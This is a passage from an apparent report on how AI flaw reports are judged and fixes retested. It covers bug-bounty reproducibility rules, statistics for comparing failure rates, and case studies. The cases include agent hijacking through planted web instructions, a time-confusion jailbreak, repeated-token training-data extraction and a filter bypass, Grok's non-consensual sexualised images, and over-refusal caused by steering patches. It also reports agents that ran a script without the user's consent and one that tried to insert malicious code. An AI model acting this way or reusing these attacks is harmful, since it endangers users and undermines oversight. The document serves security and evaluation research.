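When these details depend on the reporter, they can be missing or inconsistent, as they are in the example report that Longpre and colleagues include. The report describes an attack that recovered part of a model's weights through an API. The version field contains only a model name, "GPT-3.5-Turbo", although Chen and colleagues had found that two snapshots of GPT-3.5 behaved differently. According to the description, the attack recovered weights from two other models, ada and babbage. The field for how common the problem is contains "uncommon", with no number. The example is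 meant to illustrate a file format, but a developer who received it would still have to ask which systems the reporter had tested.

### Evidence that may be illegal to send

A researcher who saves an AI-generated image of child sexual abuse as proof of a flaw, or attaches it to a flaw report, may be breaking the law, so the usual advice to save every output can be dangerous. In many places, possessing or sending child sexual abuse material is a crime whatever the person's intentions, and this can include images generated by AI. Of the 12 systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance about this.

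FLARE-AI asks at the start whether a report involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form blocks the normal submission and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities. Child-safety organisations had recommended splitting such reports in two. The first, containing the prompts and images, would go to a specialist body, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. The second would omit the sensitive material and inform others of the model's flaw. Some experts wanted to remove free-text boxes from the second report, because even a detailed description might be illegal to distribute.

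The developer then has to take the report seriously without seeing the proof. A reporter could include the request's time and identifier, which contain no image, so the provider can check its own records. Demanding repeated runs would be much worse than demanding the original image, since each successful run could create more illegal material.

### OpenAI's 50% rule

Companies that pay for reports usually set stricter conditions than those on a form. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty, which rewards people for reporting ways to abuse its products (OpenAI, 2026). One category covers agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that another person's agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent leaks that person's data or does something harmful. OpenAI requires the behaviour to be "reproducible at least 50% of the time".

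The announcement doesn't give a number of runs, though the outcome depends heavily on it. Suppose OpenAI repeats an attack ten times and accepts it if it works at least five times. An attack with a true success rate of 40% should fail but would pass 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% should pass but would fail 17% of the time. The table gives the chance of passing when at least half the runs must succeed.

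| True success rate | 10 runs | 20 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 40% | 37% | 24% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 59% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 87% | 98% |
| 70% | 95% | 98% | over 99.99% |

A hundred runs can reliably distinguish a 40% success rate from a 60% one, but no practical number of runs can distinguish 49% from 51%. Five successes in ten runs, the lowest passing result, give a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 76% for the true success rate. If a company pays for a report with five successes in ten and rejects one with four, the difference between those results is mostly due to luck.

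Reporters could also exploit a short test by running it several times and submitting only the best result. If an attack works 40% of the time, the chance that at least one of three ten-attempt tests passes is 75%. OpenAI can prevent this by running the attack a fixed number of times on a fresh account. A longer test would also help a reporter whose attack works 60% of the time, but each run of an agent can be slow.

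The percentage also depends on what the user asked the agent to do. An agent might follow planted instructions in 80% of runs when asked to summarize a page, but in only 10% when asked for the price of a product on it. The reporter can satisfy the rule by choosing the first task, even if most users want the price and the attack would rarely work on them. Reporting the results for both tasks would give OpenAI a better idea of the risk.

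OpenAI sets no rate for its other categories. If an agent does something harmful that the list doesn't mention, a report has to indicate "plausible and material harm". A rare failure could therefore qualify if an agent deleted a user's files on its own initiative, but not if an attacker's text caused the same deletion equally rarely. The user's loss is the same in both cases, but OpenAI may treat them differently because attackers can produce many tricks that work occasionally.

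### A fixed challenge

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks, but the company accepts some through private programmes, which set a fixed task and don't require a minimum failure rate. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) gave vetted specialists ten questions about biological and chemical safety. To win $25,000, a contestant had to find a single jailbreak prompt that made GPT-5 answer all ten from a new chat without triggering moderation. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts could win $10,000, and OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success.

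This challenge tests whether one prompt works on ten different questions, so a successful prompt is unlikely to depend on the wording of any one of them. OpenAI chooses the questions in advance, so contestants can't select subjects on which the model is weak, and both sides know which answers they are looking for.

Chance still matters, because the published rules don't mention retries, and the number allowed could determine whether a prompt is likely to win. Suppose a prompt gets an answer to each question 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would clear all ten questions in one attempt only 35% of the time. If the contestant could repeat the whole set ten times, the chance of clearing it at least once would be about 99%.

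In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would turn the later version of this contest, for GPT-5.5, into an ongoing private programme and raise the main prize to $50,000. Testing of GPT-5.5 would end on 27 July, after which only GPT-5.6 would qualify. A cut-off like this avoids disputes about which model a prompt worked on, but flaws found in the older model after that date earn no reward.

Contestants have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which in the 2025 contest covered every prompt, answer and finding. Secrecy makes sense for instructions that could help someone make a weapon, but it prevents outsiders from checking how OpenAI judged the entries. A fixed challenge also works only for harms that the company has already thought of. The DEF CON organisers, for example, couldn't have set a challenge about legal advice, because they didn't know that their documentation appeared to promise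 it.

### What other companies accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied how 264 AI companies handled vulnerability reports up to August 2025. It found no public reporting channel at 36% of the companies, and only 18% mentioned AI problems in their policies. Eleven companies mentioned jailbreaks, and three of those accepted them.

Five companies excluded reports for poor reproducibility, including Meta, which excluded problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". More companies excluded problems because they had too little demonstrable impact (eight) or because the model was behaving as expected (seven). Companies would therefore reject many reports of harmful text before considering how reliably the flaw could be reproduced. For example, a company could reject a jailbreak as out of scope even if the reporter had tested it 1,000 times.

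Microsoft's policy at the time included a category for inputs that cause "a deterministic, but highly unexpected output from the model". Read literally, that would exclude most failures of hosted language models, whose outputs can vary even at temperature 0. Microsoft may have meant only that the input should cause the failure reliably. Anthropic's policy encouraged reports about the safety of its Claude models, but Longpre and colleagues describe its bounty for model safety as invitation-only. Four of the nine companies that Piao and colleagues considered most supportive of AI reports accepted otherwise excluded problems if people could reproduce them or prove them convincingly.

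Google introduced a separate reward programme for AI in October 2025. SecurityWeek reported that it excluded jailbreaks, prompt injections (planted instructions used to hijack agents) and alignment issues. Google still wanted people to report these problems, but didn't think a reward programme was the right way to deal with content. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists "rogue actions" and the theft of sensitive data among the problems that qualify, and Longpre and colleagues write that three of Google's four categories of prompt attack are in scope. Google probably judges an attack by its result, so planted text may earn a reward if it makes Gemini send someone's emails to a stranger, but not if it only makes Gemini say something rude.

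Google also pays more for better reports. The highest basic reward in its AI programme is $20,000, which adjustments can raise to $30,000, and its general reward rules include report quality as a factor. This encourages reporters to add runs and records without requiring them, so it is less strict than setting a minimum reproduction rate.

Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* explain why the company treats misuse differently from software bugs. A security vulnerability is a loophole that needs a fix, whereas a risk of abuse often comes with a useful feature that Google doesn't want to disable, so the company tries to prevent people from exploiting the feature on a large scale. Jailbreaks fit this description fairly well, since a model that can explain chemistry can also explain dangerous chemistry. But this argument is about what a company can fix, and a problem can be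 real and common even if nobody knows how to fix it. Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the public incidents involving companies in their study, while only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such content.

### How coordinators and independent testers decide

Someone whose report doesn't fit a company's programme can take it to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. In December 2024 CERT/CC told OpenAI about a jailbreak, reported by the researcher Dave Kuszmar, that confused ChatGPT about the historical period under discussion. *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), which CERT/CC published 45 days after that notice, describes its own attempt to repeat the jailbreak. ChatGPT removed the prompt and stated that it violated the usage policies, but then answered it anyway. CERT/CC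 got this result "several times in a row".

CERT/CC's test is valuable because someone other than the finder saw the failure. But the note doesn't give the number of runs, and it identifies the model only as ChatGPT-4o, a name that covered several versions. The missing number matters less here than it would for a mixed result. If "several" meant five successes in five runs, the 95% interval for the failure rate would start at 57%, so even this short test would suggest a rate above OpenAI's later 50% threshold. The evidence would be much weaker if the five successes had followed 20 unsuccessful attempts.

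A report can also lead to action without qualifying for a reward. According to the note, OpenAI had mitigated the problem, and a spokesperson thanked the finder. The same report would normally be out of scope under the 2026 Safety Bug Bounty because it describes a jailbreak.

Independent testers must also decide which flaws to report to a developer before publishing. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that Transluce, a non-profit testing organisation, adopted in August 2026 separates security vulnerabilities from other problems. A security vulnerability must be reproducible, be widely agreed to be undesirable, be likely to help malicious people cause harm soon, and have a specific, feasible technical fix. These vulnerabilities include the most severe failures of a model's safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce generally tells the developer about them first and waits no more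 than 60 days before publishing, unless both sides agree to a longer delay.

The other group, behavioural flaws, contains most of what Transluce studies, including flattery, manipulation and poor responses to people in mental distress. For these, it decides case by case whether to warn the developer. It considers whether a fix is likely and whether the public would be safer knowing at once. For example, if a chatbot encourages delusions, publishing early could help people choose a different one and would be of little use to attackers.

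The distinction is sensible for deciding when to publish, but it is a less reliable guide to the strength of evidence. A jailbreak that works in 3% of runs is reproducible only by someone who makes enough attempts, so other people need to reproduce the rate. Flattery that appears in 90% of a model's conversations would be easier to reproduce than many security bugs, even if nobody has a fix. Transluce partly avoids the problem by promising examples of both kinds of flaw that are "specific, representative, and reproducible". Representativeness matters because an example can be genuine and repeatable, yet much worse than the model's usual behaviour. Transluce may keep back some of its attack texts so that it can test a fix with prompts the developer hasn't seen.

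### The argument over minimum failure rates

The best reason to require a minimum failure rate is the work it takes to check reports. If a prompt fails half the time, a developer who runs it five times has a 97% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it fails 1% of the time, the developer needs about 300 runs for a similar chance, and about 300 more to get useful evidence that a fix worked. An automated search can also find rare failures much faster than a panel can review them, and many of those may be false alarms.

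A high threshold also directs rewards to attacks that criminals could use with little effort. An attacker who needs 1,000 attempts may draw the provider's attention or lose the account. OpenAI wants attacks that work "reliably", and a public programme without that condition could attract the same flood of minor examples that the DEF CON panel had to stop.

Software security, by contrast, has never required an attack to work most of the time. The OpenSSH attack almost always failed, but it was still dangerous because an attacker could keep trying. Some attacks on agents can also be repeated. If planted text hijacks an agent in 5% of runs and the attacker can try 50 times, the chance of at least one success is 92%.

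An attacker may not need to retry, because one text can reach many agents. If 50,000 agents read a web page and its hidden instructions work on 2% of them, the attacker hijacks about 1,000. An attack that works 60% of the time but reaches only 100 agents hijacks about 60. Only the second attack meets the 50% rule.

Severity also matters when setting a threshold for how often a flaw must recur. In AISI's test of agents, the worst model took action against real people or organisations in only 21% of its runs. Requiring every flaw to appear in at least 50% of runs would have excluded the whole finding, including the attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project.

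A company can estimate the damage from a flaw by multiplying the failure rate under the triggering conditions by the number of times people encounter those conditions and by the harm from each failure. A reporter can estimate the failure rate, but usually only the company knows how often people encounter the conditions. A company that screens reports by failure rate alone therefore rejects some before anyone has estimated the damage.

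A minimum success rate is easier to defend as a condition for payment than as a condition for reading a report. A company has a limited budget for rewards and can reasonably spend it on reliable attacks. When it decides which reports to investigate, it could ask for the number of runs and successes, whatever the rate, and decide how much more evidence it needs based on the flaw's severity. Ten successes in 1,000 runs would be enough to investigate an agent that sends money to strangers, but perhaps not a chatbot that swears.

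Reading more reports would still cost money, and a small developer might receive more than it could handle. Grouping similar reports would help. Security researchers consulted about FLARE-AI suggested detecting duplicates by meaning, since people often submit the same flaw with slightly different wording. Someone who reads 50 such reports separately might take each one for a fluke, but reading them together could show that the failure is broad, even if each prompt works less than half the time.

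## Testing whether a flaw has been fixed

When a developer says it has fixed a flaw, somebody should repeat the original test. If the failure doesn't appear, the fix may have worked. But the model may also have passed by chance, the tester may have used different conditions from the reporter's, or an unrelated update to the system may have changed the result.

A report to OpenAI's bug bounty shows how hard it is to tell a flaw that has been fixed from one that just hasn't reappeared. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes telling the company that ChatGPT had shown him sensitive information unrelated to his conversation, which he believed was another user's medical data. A reviewer closed the report as "Not reproducible". OpenAI reopened it after an internal review confirmed an underlying problem that "occurred only in narrow conditions", then fixed the problem and paid him $2,000. It did not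 confirm that the information belonged to another user. It also gave no details of the fix, so Uzonyi can't test it properly. If he tried again and saw nothing unusual, the problem could still exist, as it did when the reviewer closed his report.

### Which explanation to rule out first

The tester should first rule out a difference in conditions, because more runs cannot correct for a wrong set-up. This means comparing the new request with the original, including the system prompt, settings, tools and files. The best check is to run the test on the old version, if the provider still offers it. If the old version fails about as often as the reporter said, the set-up is right, and the tester can run the same test on the new version. If the old version is no longer available, the reporter can repeat the test from the original account. If the flaw does not appear there either, a difference in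 conditions is a less likely explanation for its absence.

Next is chance. The tester needs enough runs that an unchanged model would very probably have failed at least once.

Even if the failure rate really has fallen, an unrelated update may be the cause. For example, a provider might release a version that happens to be more cautious while its engineers are still investigating a report. The failures would stop, but nobody would have dealt with their cause, and the next update could bring them back. The best evidence is the provider's own dates for its updates and any fix. Without them, an outsider can look for signs of a broader update by checking whether answers to neutral prompts changed at the same time.

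A deliberate fix is the likeliest explanation only after these three checks, and the tester still has to find out how much it covers.

### Comparing the rates before and after

Suppose a prompt fails in 6 of 20 runs before a change and in none of 20 runs after it. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, starts by assuming that the change made no difference. The 6 failures could then have fallen anywhere among the 40 runs. The chance that all of them fell among the first 20 is

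C(20, 6) / C(40, 6) = 38,760 / 3,838,380 = 0.010

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The test also counts the equally extreme opposite result, with all 6 failures after the change. This doubles the figure to 0.02, which statisticians call the p-value. If the change had no effect, a difference this large would appear only about 2% of the time. Researchers conventionally treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference.

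| Failures before | Failures after | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 20 | 0 in 20 | 0.49 |
| 4 in 20 | 0 in 20 | 0.11 |
| 5 in 20 | 0 in 20 | 0.047 |
| 6 in 20 | 0 in 20 | 0.02 |
| 10 in 100 | 0 in 100 | 0.002 |

A fall from 2 failures in 20 runs to 0 in 20 doesn't show whether the fix worked, because an unchanged model would produce a difference that large about half the time. The tester needs more runs to find out.

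If the tester knows that the flaw's true rate was 10% of runs, 29 clean runs are enough, because an unchanged model would pass them all less than 5% of the time. But a reporter who saw 2 failures in 20 runs doesn't know the true rate. It could have been as low as 2.8%, and a model with that rate would pass 29 runs 44% of the time. Fisher's test accounts for this uncertainty and requires 68 clean runs after the change for a p-value below 0.05. If reporters do more runs at the start, the developer needs fewer later.

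The "before" runs shouldn't come from the search that found the prompt, or the rate will probably fall on a second test even if nothing has changed. The judge must stay the same too, since the choice of judge affects how much a defence seems to help, as Mu points out. A tester who switches to a better judge should also use it on the outputs saved before the fix.

A flaw can remain even after a convincing fall in its failure rate. By the rule of three, if 20 runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 15%. *SkillSecurer* (2026) reports a partial fix. It tested patches to five agent skills (packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular job), running each skill six times before patching and six times after. Unsafe behaviour fell from 13 of the 30 runs to 3. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.007, so the patches almost certainly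 helped. For one skill alone, though, the count fell from 3 in 6 to 1 in 6, with a p-value of 0.55.

The records of the three remaining failures are more useful than the count. In one, the patch required the agent to show a warning and wait for the user's agreement, but the agent ran the script immediately. In the other two, the new warning was in a troubleshooting section that the agents never reached. Moving the warning might solve the second problem, but the first would need something stronger than an instruction.

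### Blocking a prompt and removing a weakness

A fix can stop the reported attack but leave the underlying weakness in place. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from ordinary software. A malicious archive could make plexus-utils, a library that unpacks archives, write a file outside the chosen folder. In 2016 the project added a check that the file's destination began with the folder's path, which stopped the reported attack. But the check compared the two paths as plain text, so if the folder was named "target", a file bound for a neighbouring folder named "target_EVIL" still passed. The project fixed this in 2025.

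Iranmanesh and colleagues used AI agents to look for gaps in patches for 101 known software vulnerabilities. One agent wrote a working exploit, another patched the program until the exploit failed, and the first agent then attacked the patched program. In 41% of runs, it found a different exploit for the same vulnerability.

Their system labels each attempt reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. A timeout or a program that fails to start is inconclusive, because otherwise a broken test would look like a successful fix. Testers of language models need the same third category for server errors and empty replies. The system also tests the final patch with exploits that neither agent has seen. A developer who knows the exact prompts in the final test could block only those, so someone else should write the test variants and keep them from the developer.

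Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, built a test of this kind for language models. For each model, they found 50 prompts that had made it give a harmful answer. Another model wrote 19 harmful variants of each prompt, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings. It also wrote ten harmless prompts for each original, five with the same structure and five that used its harmful words innocently. They then tested four patching methods, which all push the model towards refusing by adjusting its internal numbers as it runs, without changing its weights. The table gives the results for one small Gemma model.

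| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 18.2% | 98.8% |
| CAST | 58.5% | 76.8% |
| AlphaSteer | 65.8% | 94.8% |
| AST | 87.1% | 28.4% |
| AdaSteer | 87.6% | 86.7% |

AST and AdaSteer stopped almost the same share of harmful prompts, but AST also made the model refuse 72% of the harmless ones. A tester who tried only harmful prompts would have rated the two methods equally good. A general test of ability can also miss this problem. With CAST, the model's score on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, fell by only half a percentage point, while the share of harmless prompts it refused rose by 22 points.

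Without any patch, the model refused 18% of the paraphrased harmful prompts, although it had answered every original. A small Qwen model refused 40%. If a tester tries a single paraphrase after a fix and the model refuses, it may have refused that paraphrase before the fix too. Paraphrases are therefore informative only if someone with access to the old version also runs them on it.

### Training data from ChatGPT

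The best-documented narrow fix to a hosted model followed the publication of *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023). The paper showed that prompts involving heavy repetition could make ChatGPT stop using its usual chatbot style and sometimes reproduce text from its training data. The team confirmed this by searching about nine terabytes of web text for exact matches at least 50 tokens long. They recovered more than 10,000 examples for about $200. Their article *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* reports that over 5% of the output from the strongest version of the attack was copied from training data. One response contained a real email address and phone number.

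| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July 2023 | Milad Nasr notices the odd behaviour |
| 31 July 2023 | The team finds the output in a public dataset and realises what it is |
| 30 August 2023 | The team sends OpenAI a draft of the paper |
| 28 November 2023 | The team publishes, after a 90-day wait |
| 24 January 2024 | Dropbox tells OpenAI about variants that still work |
| 29 January 2024 | Dropbox finds that OpenAI now blocks those variants |

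Around the time of publication, OpenAI began to filter prompts that repeated a single token many times. Anyone who then tried the published attack would have thought the flaw was fixed. 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* reports that the outlet's own attempt ended in a denial. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Now Refuses To Repeat A Word Forever, Here's Why* describes an outright refusal, while Mezha.Media describes ChatGPT repeating a word several dozen times before an error message appeared. The results may have differed because OpenAI had one control on prompts and another on outputs, or because the testers reached different versions.

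Nasr and colleagues had warned that such a filter would patch their exploit without fixing the vulnerability. They compared it to a firewall that drops any web request containing a particular database command. The firewall stops that command, but the program behind it is still open to other commands. In ChatGPT's case, a filter does not change the vulnerability, which was that the model had memorised a great deal of text and that an unusual prompt could undo the training that normally hid it. The distinction matters because a developer who receives an exploit is tempted to make the smallest change that stops it.

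Breitenbach and Wood (2024), two engineers at the file-storage company Dropbox, soon showed that the warning was right. In *Bye Bye Bye*, they report that repeating a sequence of two or more tokens got past the filter and still produced memorised text. This worked on GPT-4 as well as GPT-3.5, although the original paper had covered only GPT-3.5. On GPT-4 the copied passage didn't appear every time, so a single attempt could have missed it. OpenAI confirmed the findings and widened its filter within five days of the report. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe two attacks that recovered thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and similar models, which suggests that the weakness did not depend on one kind of prompt.

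The filter was still worth having because it stopped an easy attack that anybody could copy from a news story, and retraining the model would have taken much longer. OpenAI could reasonably have called the filter a temporary measure and kept the report open.

### Grok's image restrictions

A fix may also cover one product and miss another that uses the same model. Chan (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* that governments around the world criticised Grok in January 2026 for making sexualised images of women and children without consent. X then announced restrictions, including a block on such images in Grok's public posts.

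For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine journalists tested the restrictions. They gave Grok's chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, telling it that the people shown had not consented. The rates and intervals here are calculated from the counts in Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

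| Round | Prompts | Sexualised images | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% | 70% to 90% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% | 53% to 80% |

Grok's public account no longer produced as many of the images, but the chatbot still made them. In 31 of the 45 cases in the first round, the journalists had also warned that the person was particularly vulnerable. When given the same or nearly identical requests, ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused them all, so a chatbot can refuse such requests reliably.

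The fall from 82% to 67% is much weaker evidence. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.15, so chance could explain the fall, and so could a different mix of prompts in the second round. Both rounds also took place after X announced the restrictions, so they can show only that the chatbot still failed often, not how much the restrictions changed its behaviour.

The 24 attempts that didn't produce a sexualised image are hard to interpret too. Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven of them. In others it didn't respond, gave a generic error message or made a picture of somebody else. Some of these may have been service faults rather than safeguards, so Iranmanesh and colleagues would probably class them as inconclusive.

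xAI could have cleared up much of this by saying what it had changed and when. Reuters asked X and xAI what, if anything, they had altered between the two rounds, and neither answered the question. To requests for comment, xAI repeatedly sent the reply "Legacy Media Lies".

### Later versions

A fix in one version may not carry over to the next. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 tasks. The newer model broke the rules less often in five families and more often in four. The clearest increases were 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT.

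Rerunning the old prompt on each new version takes little effort and is worth doing, but the flaw may remain even if that prompt no longer works. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) ran an automated search for attacks on four generations of Google's Gemma models. The attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4, but attacks found on one generation worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. Someone who reran only the Gemma 2 attacks on Gemma 3 would have seen nearly all of them fail and might have concluded that the newer model was safer, although a new search found it easier to attack. The study ran only three searches per model, so its ranking of the generations is tentative, but the low transfer rates alone are a good reason to run a new search on each version.

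Testing should also include the versions between the first and the newest. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of security flaws in code written by models, found that comparing only the first and newest versions from three developers would show an improvement and hide a decline in between. That decline appeared with 50 attempts per task but not with one. A retest should therefore use the same number of attempts as the original test. If attackers can retry the flaw, the retest should report both the rate per run and the chance of at least one failure.

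### Making retests possible

Most of these difficulties come from the tester's lack of access or information, and providers could supply more of both.

A provider could keep old versions available to researchers. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* covers the models it withdraws, and Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes the company's promise to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as it exists. Anthropic still retires models, though it lists "limitations on research" among the drawbacks. Keeping the weights doesn't by itself let anybody use them, and The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* notes that retirement normally ends public access. But paying users can still use Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026. Before that, *Economics of Claude 3 Inference* reported that researchers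 could also apply for access by submitting an outline of their project.

Running old models is expensive. Anthropic says the cost and complexity rise roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. *Economics of Claude 3 Inference* also describes this as a real problem, but its analysis suggests other ways to solve it. Retests need far less capacity than serving ordinary customers does, so a provider could load an old model for a few days when a serious report requires it.

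Keeping an old version available also creates a security risk, because that version still has the flaw. If anyone could use it, the fix would protect only people who chose the new version. Restricting access to vetted researchers reduces this risk but excludes many of the people who find flaws. A provider could instead run the reporter's prompts on both versions and send back all the outputs. This keeps the old model private, but the reporter has to trust the provider's results unless an independent tester watches the test.

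If a developer fixed a flaw with a filter, the old weights alone are not enough to reproduce it. To recreate ChatGPT as it was in October 2023, OpenAI would have needed the old filters as well as the old model. It may be more useful for a vetted tester to try the attack on the current model with the new filter switched off, because this shows whether the model still has the weakness.

Keeping a dated record of each fix would take far fewer resources. For every accepted report, the provider could tell the reporter when the fix went live, which products it covers, and whether it changed the weights, a filter or the system prompt. Breitenbach and Wood had to send prompts to work out when OpenAI had widened its filter. If attackers could infer from the mention of a filter that the weakness remains, the provider could give the reporter that detail in confidence.

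The reporter and provider could also agree on the retest's prompts, number of runs, judge, and passing failure rate before anyone starts on the fix. Neither side could then change these criteria after seeing the results. For a flaw that appeared in 10% of runs, they might require 300 clean runs, which would suggest a remaining rate of no more than about 1%. They might also require tests on unseen variants and some harmless prompts. For agents, 300 runs could take days, so the parties might accept fewer for a minor flaw and require more for one that could empty a bank account.

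Such an agreement takes staff time, so a small developer couldn't negotiate one for every report. A coordinator could publish a standard version for common kinds of flaw. The agreement would also have to protect the reporter's account from suspension, because hundreds of harmful requests in a row look like an attack. The main weakness is that the provider might prepare for the test instead of fixing the flaw. Testing with prompt variants the provider hasn't seen makes this harder, but each set works only once because the provider can read every prompt in its logs.
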